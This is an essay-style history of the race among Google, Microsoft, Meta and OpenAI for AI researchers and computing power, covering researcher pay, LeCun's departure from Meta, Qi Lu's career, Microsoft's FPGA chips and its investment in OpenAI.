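The publisher of Metz's book describes "a new kind of arms race" between Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk helped found in 2015. *Wired* also called it a race when it printed the auction chapter as *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021). The scarce resource in such a race is a small number of people, and the evidence is what companies paid for them.

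The largest of the early purchases was DeepMind, the London start-up that had dropped out of Hinton's auction. Facebook tried to buy it too, but Google got it in January 2014. Metz gives the price as $650 million. Google did not announce one, and the first reports disagreed: *Re/code* had $400 million, *The Information* more than $500 million, and *The Guardian* £400 million, which was then about $660 million. The British figure fits Metz's, and the lowest one may simply be the right number with the wrong currency sign. DeepMind had about 50 employees, so Google paid around $13 million for each, or $8 million on the lowest report. It had paid nearly $15 million a head for the three people of DNNresearch. (These are prices for companies, with their ideas and software, and not for people alone.)

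The book also uses a comparison between AI researchers and NFL quarterbacks by Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research. Lee was more specific in the original *Bloomberg Businessweek* report of January 2014, where he said that a top deep learning expert had cost about the same as a top quarterback *prospect*. Prospects earn much less than established stars. Andrew Luck, the first player chosen in the 2012 draft, signed for about $22 million over four years, while Aaron Rodgers, an established star, agreed to a contract extension in 2013 worth about $22 million a year. Lee's comparison therefore suggests something like $5 million a year for the very best researchers, though he may not have meant it literally.

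Most researchers earned far less than the famous few, but they were also in short supply. Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that DeepMind's staff had cost it $138 million the year before. That was an average of $345,000 for each of its 400 employees, about a sixteenth of Luck's yearly pay. Companies were by then hiring in large numbers. At the 2017 NIPS conference, according to Quartz's *Inside the world’s biggest and most important AI conference*, they made offers to students who had not finished their doctorates, and an Uber recruiter was filling posts in "literally everything in machine learning". The rapper Flo Rida performed at Intel's party.

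### People, data and computing power

Reviewers mostly liked the book's focus on people. John Gilbey in *Times Higher Education* found Metz's account richly detailed. The reviewer for 3M Health Information Systems had worked in AI for four decades, mostly on the symbolic side, where programmers write rules and facts instead of training networks. He had known nothing about how the change to deep learning came about. *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, a *Financial Times* review on FT中文网, describes a long feud between two "tribes" of AI researchers.

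In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, complains that Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) and an unwitting press have spent a decade presenting LeCun as the inventor of ideas that came from others. He was responding to a newspaper profile whose headline presented LeCun as a lone genius. Marcus is an old opponent of LeCun's, but the history of convolutional networks partly supports him, since Fukushima had the architecture first. LeCun did not always discourage the legend. He once told *Wired* that deep learning was "a conspiracy" between Hinton, Bengio and himself.

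A more serious difficulty is that the same people had been around for decades. LeCun had a working convolutional network in 1989, but nobody offered him a laboratory for it in 2005. The main changes between 2005 and 2013 were a greater supply of labelled examples and fast, cheap computation on GPUs. An anonymous review of Metz's book more or less concedes this when it praises the book's characters for keeping a discredited idea alive until computing power and data proved them right. Metz doesn't deny it, and said in a talk covered by the Computer History Museum's *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* that only a few very large companies have the data, processing power and capital to develop AI applications.

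Data and computing power explain the timing well, but they explain less well why Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which all had plenty of both, did not get the same results at the same time. The best defense of the book is that expertise and machines are worth more together than apart. Suppose a company is about to spend $K$ on AI, and one researcher would make that spending more productive by a fraction $\delta$ than the next-best hire would. The company should be willing to pay that researcher up to about $\delta K$ more. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's planned spending on AI in the United States at over $600 billion in three years. With $K$ that large, an extra $100 million is worth paying if $\delta$ is one part in 6,000.

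This also explains why pay for the top researchers rose enormously over the next decade. If experts had been expensive in 2013 only because so few people had studied neural networks, a decade of new doctorates should have brought their pay down. The weak point of this explanation is $\delta$, which nobody can measure in advance. A company can easily mistake a researcher who was present at a breakthrough for one who caused it.

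Andrew Ng, who led early deep learning work at Google, goes further and argues that Jensen Huang's example refutes the idea that people are replaceable. In *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, a newsletter written the week after Huang resigned from the chipmaker Nvidia, Ng recalls that Huang supported his teams' work on GPUs and turned the company towards deep learning before most people saw the point. This is one example, from an admirer, but it is well chosen because Huang's decision helped to produce the computing power.

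### Meta tries again

In April 2025 Meta released a new language model, Llama 4, which was poorly received. Zuckerberg again began recruiting in person. iTiger's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*, a reposted newspaper report, describes $100 million packages for a select few and quotes a recruit who called the aim a "transfusion" from the country's leading laboratories. Zuckerberg also used his house at Lake Tahoe to court recruits.

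The $100 million figure needs some care, because a signing bonus differs from a package paid over several years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June that Meta was offering signing bonuses of that size, but Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, denied receiving one. Still, *The New York Times* reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years, roughly eleven times the value of Luck's contract. The newspaper compared such deals with those of basketball stars.

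Meta spent far more on Scale AI, a company that supplied labelled training data. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang was an entrepreneur with no research record comparable to LeCun's. The most expensive recruitment of the year is therefore consistent with an arms race, but not with the idea that everyone is fighting over a few scientists.

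LeCun had given up the day-to-day running of FAIR in 2018 to become chief AI scientist. Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, still listed research as one of his organisation's pillars in an interview with the investor Matt Turck (Turck, in *Facebook as an AI company*). In 2025 LeCun began reporting to Wang, who wrote in an August memo that FAIR would supply ideas for the large models that TBD Lab, a small group of star recruits, was training. In October *The Information* reported that FAIR's papers had to pass an additional review before publication. Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. On 11 November Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company.

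In January 2026 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that Wang was inexperienced in research and that the Llama 4 team had fudged its test results a little. His main disagreement was scientific. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a talk in which LeCun explained his departure and called large language models, which learn by predicting text, a dead end. He wants "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. The idea goes back to his early years at FAIR. In 2015 he told *Popular Science* that if you hear that someone picked up a bottle and left the room, you know the person stood up, walked and went through the door, and that the bottle is gone. The AI systems of the time could not make these inferences, and he admitted that his laboratory had lots of ideas for teaching them which "just don't work that well".

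LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to pursue the idea, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, led the team behind Facebook's M. The company's main technique, JEPA, trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Tech Times reports that in May 2026 researchers around LeCun published a proof in support of that training target, along with evidence that current models are still brittle. Meanwhile, language models have kept improving, including Meta's. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), from Meta, announced gains in coding and multi-step tasks. LeCun has not softened his view on the subject of the Musk dinner either. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

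Meta continued to hire researchers without LeCun. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, reported that Dawn Song, a computer security specialist from Berkeley, became Meta's vice president for AI research in June 2026. Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* adds that she joined Superintelligence Labs with the two other founders of her security company. In August, Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that Meta had hired Metz, who had left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI earlier in the year. FAIR's position is less clear. Meta's research website credits its September model to Superintelligence Labs, and the company's new research hires have drawn attention to Song's post rather than to FAIR's leadership.

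The two conditions LeCun insisted on in 2013 held until he left. He never had to move to California, and Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, still introduces him as a professor at NYU. The freedom Zuckerberg had promised him was gone by the summer of 2025, when he began reporting to Wang. At about the same time, FAIR lost its separation from the company's main models, and its researchers could no longer count on publishing without further review.

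## Qi Lu and Microsoft's later attempts to catch up

Facebook had to build its research laboratory from nothing in 2013. Microsoft had run a large one since 1991, and some of its researchers were using deep networks for speech before Hinton's auction. Qi Lu, whom Metz follows in chapter 12, wanted the rest of the company to use deep networks too.

Lu finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1996 and went to an IBM laboratory in San Jose, where, according to a profile by Bails, he insisted on working on internet projects. Two years later he joined Yahoo as a rank-and-file engineer, and he rose to run about 3,000 engineers in search and advertising. Microsoft put him in charge of its online business, including search, in 2009. Globes' *Search could be a whole lot better* reports that the online business lost $543 million on sales of $690 million in the last quarter of 2010. Google made a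 profit of $3 billion in the same quarter. In 2013 Lu took over Office as well.

### The backwards bicycle

Metz heads the chapter with a quotation, probably from Lu: "It is not that people at Google drink different waters." The remark implies that Google's people were not inherently different from those at other companies. If so, Google's lead must have come from the work it gave them and the habits they formed doing it.

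Lu explained his view of habits in November 2017 on a podcast from Y Combinator (2017), an investor in start-ups. He had wanted to know why Microsoft failed at mobile phones even though it worked very hard, bought Nokia's phone business and built the voice assistant Cortana. Rebecca Henderson, a Harvard professor who studies why established companies fail when technology changes, convinced him that the trouble was "muscle memory". A mature company learned decades ago how to talk to customers, do research and design products, and it still does these things the same way without thinking. Even if the chief executive orders everyone to figure out mobile, they will produce a PC program on a smaller screen.

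Lu's colleague Bill Buxton suggested that he try a "backwards brain bike", which steers left when the rider turns the handlebars right. They built one and three of them practised on it, and Lu broke his left hip. He said that an adult who can already ride needs about eight months of daily practice to learn it, and then can no longer ride a normal bicycle. He meant this to show how hard it is to unlearn something people do unconsciously.

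In this telling, the story is about phones, and it fits deep learning less well. In the same interview, Lu described the engineering cultures of Microsoft, Google and Baidu as very similar: very strong in algorithms and large-scale computing, and weak in product design. If so, muscle memory cannot explain why Google moved faster than Microsoft in AI. An old habit even helped Microsoft's speech group, which arrived at its best network design partly because it wanted to keep its existing decoder.

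Lu said that even a million great engineers could not write a program that understands conversation, because such a system has to learn from examples. Google's search engine had far more users than Bing, so it collected far more examples of what people type and click. Google had gained that advantage by winning at search years earlier, and Microsoft could not have matched it quickly by changing its culture.

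### Lu's departure

On 29 September 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, told employees that Lu was leaving to recover from "health conditions caused by a prior injury". CRN's *Microsoft Applications And Services Exec Qi Lu Steps Down For Reported Recuperation* dates the bicycle accident to several months earlier. Lu told Y Combinator that he needed a second operation and that his job was too important to leave half-done.

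The email, which MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016) reproduces, also announced a new AI and Research Group of more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers under Harry Shum. Nadella wrote that the group brought Microsoft's researchers together with all its AI product teams for the first time. Bing and Cortana moved into it from Lu's division. So on the day Lu left, almost four years after the auction, Microsoft made roughly the kind of change he had wanted.

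Baidu (2017) named Lu president and chief operating officer on 16 January 2017, in charge of products, technology, sales, marketing and operations. He said he chose Baidu because AI was the next big wave and China had a "structural advantage" in it, as certain kinds of data were easier to acquire there. He talked at length about Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars, and predicted that within three to five years China would have more self-driving cars on the road, and more kinds of them, than other countries.

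On 18 May 2018 Baidu (2018) announced that Lu would step down as chief operating officer in July, for personal and family reasons, but remain vice chairman. Reporters suspected infighting among the managers. Lu denied it and told Caixin Global that he wanted to spend time with his family in the United States (*Baidu Executive Denies His Departure Due to Management Issues*, 2018).

### A bet on reprogrammable chips

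In December 2012, the month of the auction, the chip researcher Doug Burger pitched Project Catapult to Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive. The project would put field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, into Microsoft's servers. Metz described the meeting four years later in the *Wired* article "Microsoft Bets Its Future on a Reprogrammable Computer Chip".

An ordinary processor follows a list of instructions using fixed circuits, whereas engineers can rearrange an FPGA's circuits after the chip is made. An FPGA consists of many small lookup tables with switchable wiring between them. A table with two inputs stores four answers, one for each combination of off and on. If it stores 0, 1, 1, 0, it detects when exactly one input is on, which is the problem that a single layer of weights cannot solve. If it stores 0, 0, 0, 1 instead, it detects when both are on. Engineers join thousands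 of these tables into a circuit for one task, and can later load a different circuit onto the same chip.

GPUs, by contrast, work best on many inputs at once. Suppose a layer connects $n$ units to $n$ others. To process $B$ inputs together, the chip reads $n^2$ weights from memory and does $Bn^2$ multiplications, or $B$ multiplications for each weight it reads. If it could do 100 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, a single input would use only 1% of its capacity, and it would need a batch of 100 to keep busy. Batches that large are practical in training, where millions of examples are available, but a search engine would have to delay a user's query until 99 others arrived.

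Microsoft's system for running neural networks on FPGAs, Project Brainwave, avoids the problem by dividing a network among many chips, so each chip can keep its share of the weights in its own fast memory. *FPGA-accelerated machine learning inference as a service for particle physics computing* (2019) describes physicists' tests of Brainwave and notes that FPGAs, unlike GPUs, do not need batches to perform well. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (2022) adds that engineers can use a shorter number format on the chip with negligible loss of accuracy, and that data can flow from the computer network straight into the circuit with very little delay.

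An FPGA's switchable wiring takes up space and slows the chip down. According to *ZynqNet* (2020), Google also considered FPGAs for deep learning but then designed a custom chip. Google had this chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in its data centres by 2015. Its circuits do one kind of arithmetic extremely efficiently but can't be rewired. Microsoft's FPGAs are therefore the better choice unless engineers can guess several years ahead what networks will need.

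Lu provided the first use for Catapult, which was originally meant to speed up the ranking of results in Bing, the search engine he ran. *Reconfigurable Hardware Accelerators* (2017) dates the start of the project to 2011, so work was under way before Burger's pitch. Microsoft began with a separate cluster of FPGAs, then put one in each server with a private network between them, and finally placed them between each server and the data centre's main network, where they could also handle network traffic for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *FPGA-based Accelerators of Deep Learning Networks for Learning and Classification* (2019) records that the Catapult team reported a twofold speedup of Bing's ranking in 2014.

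By the time of the *Wired* article, Microsoft planned to put an FPGA in almost every new server. ETCentric's *Microsoft Speeds Up AI with New Programmable FPGA Chips* repeats the article's claim that the chips could do a neural network's work in 23 milliseconds instead of four seconds. That is about 170 times faster, though the comparison was presumably with ordinary processors, not GPUs.

Catapult met Lu's need to run a trained network quickly for one user at a time, but it did little for training and was poorly suited to large language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 3 gigabytes, while an FPGA of that period had tens of megabytes of fast memory. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system of four FPGA cards with extra memory that runs GPT-2 at about 120 tokens, or pieces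 of words, a second. It also lists the difficulty of programming FPGAs as the main obstacle to their use. Microsoft announced Maia, its own custom AI chip, in 2023, seven years after Google announced its first.

### Microsoft's research record

Meanwhile, Microsoft's researchers continued to succeed. In December 2015 Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, of the company's Beijing laboratory, published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The paper reported that on a standard set of small images, a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the training examples. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

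Their remedy was to make passing the input along the default. A block of layers that would have computed $F(x)$ from its input $x$ computes

$$y = x + F(x)$$

instead, so to leave $x$ alone the block only has to push its weights towards zero. This also helps backpropagation. For a single unit the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $1 + F'(x)$, and the 1 carries the error signal back even where $F'(x)$ is tiny. (He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing signals were the original trouble, because they had already adjusted the plain networks to prevent them.)

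The resulting ResNet had up to 152 layers. A combination of several such networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57%. An error means that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses out of 1,000 labels. Google had won the year before with 6.7%, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had won in 2012 with 15.3%. Three years after losing the auction, Microsoft had reached an error rate less than a quarter of the Toronto group's.

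Kaiming He left for Facebook in 2016, and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese start-up. Microsoft could not keep the idea to itself either, because the paper explained it fully.

Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In October 2016 a Microsoft team that included Dong Yu and Frank Seide reported a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, down from about 16% for their first deep network. Professional transcribers hired for comparison also scored 5.9%, and Microsoft announced "human parity". The claim was somewhat generous, because IBM tested human transcribers a few months later and measured an error rate of 5.1%. Microsoft's system matched that figure in August 2017. By then Yu had left for the Chinese company Tencent and Li Deng for the hedge fund Citadel.

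This record suggests that Microsoft did not miss deep learning. It had the researchers, published the results and used speech recognition in its products. It was weaker at keeping those researchers, and it did not build the very large training systems that mattered next. Lu seems to have known which labs were leading the field. When asked in 2017 about the very top end of research, he named DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

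### Buying access to OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The best evidence of its reasons is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June that year with the subject "Thoughts on OpenAI". A court released a redacted copy in 2024 in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Scott admitted that he had been dismissive when OpenAI and DeepMind were competing at games. He changed his mind when the same methods began to work on language. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training large models, he became "very, very worried". His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million weights. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model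 for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put it into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott judged that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Scott was arguing for a deal, which gave him a reason to exaggerate Microsoft's problems, but the BERT example is specific and embarrassing enough to be credible. It is also ironic, because every layer of BERT uses the shortcut connections that Kaiming He's group at Microsoft had made standard. Scott wrote that Microsoft had very smart people in Bing, vision and speech, but that the core deep learning teams were small and had limited computing power. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

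OpenAI spent most of Microsoft's investment on Azure. In return, Microsoft got early use of OpenAI's models and a customer whose needs forced it to build much larger computers. In May 2020 it announced one with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's use. Google's engineers may have pulled ahead because they had harder problems to solve in search, and Microsoft's engineers now had similarly hard problems to solve for OpenAI.

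Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did extremely well. It had committed about $13 billion by October 2025, when a reorganisation of OpenAI left it with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The partnership also let Microsoft sell AI features in Office and Azure years before it could have built comparable models itself. In March 2025, when Microsoft was worth $3 trillion, Nadella spoke to investors about the partnership and the world's need for more computing power in Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025).

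Bing, where Lu had started, gained much less. Microsoft added an OpenAI model to it in February 2023, and two years later Google still handled about nine in ten of the world's searches.

Even with access to OpenAI's technology, Microsoft still depended on the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The following March, it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection to build consumer AI. His group released its first large language model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, but it ranked well below the leading models in public comparisons. The 2019 deal had made up for the commercial cost of falling behind, but six years later Microsoft was still trying to close the technical gap that Scott had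 described. Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. In January 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in business that commercial customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet delivered.
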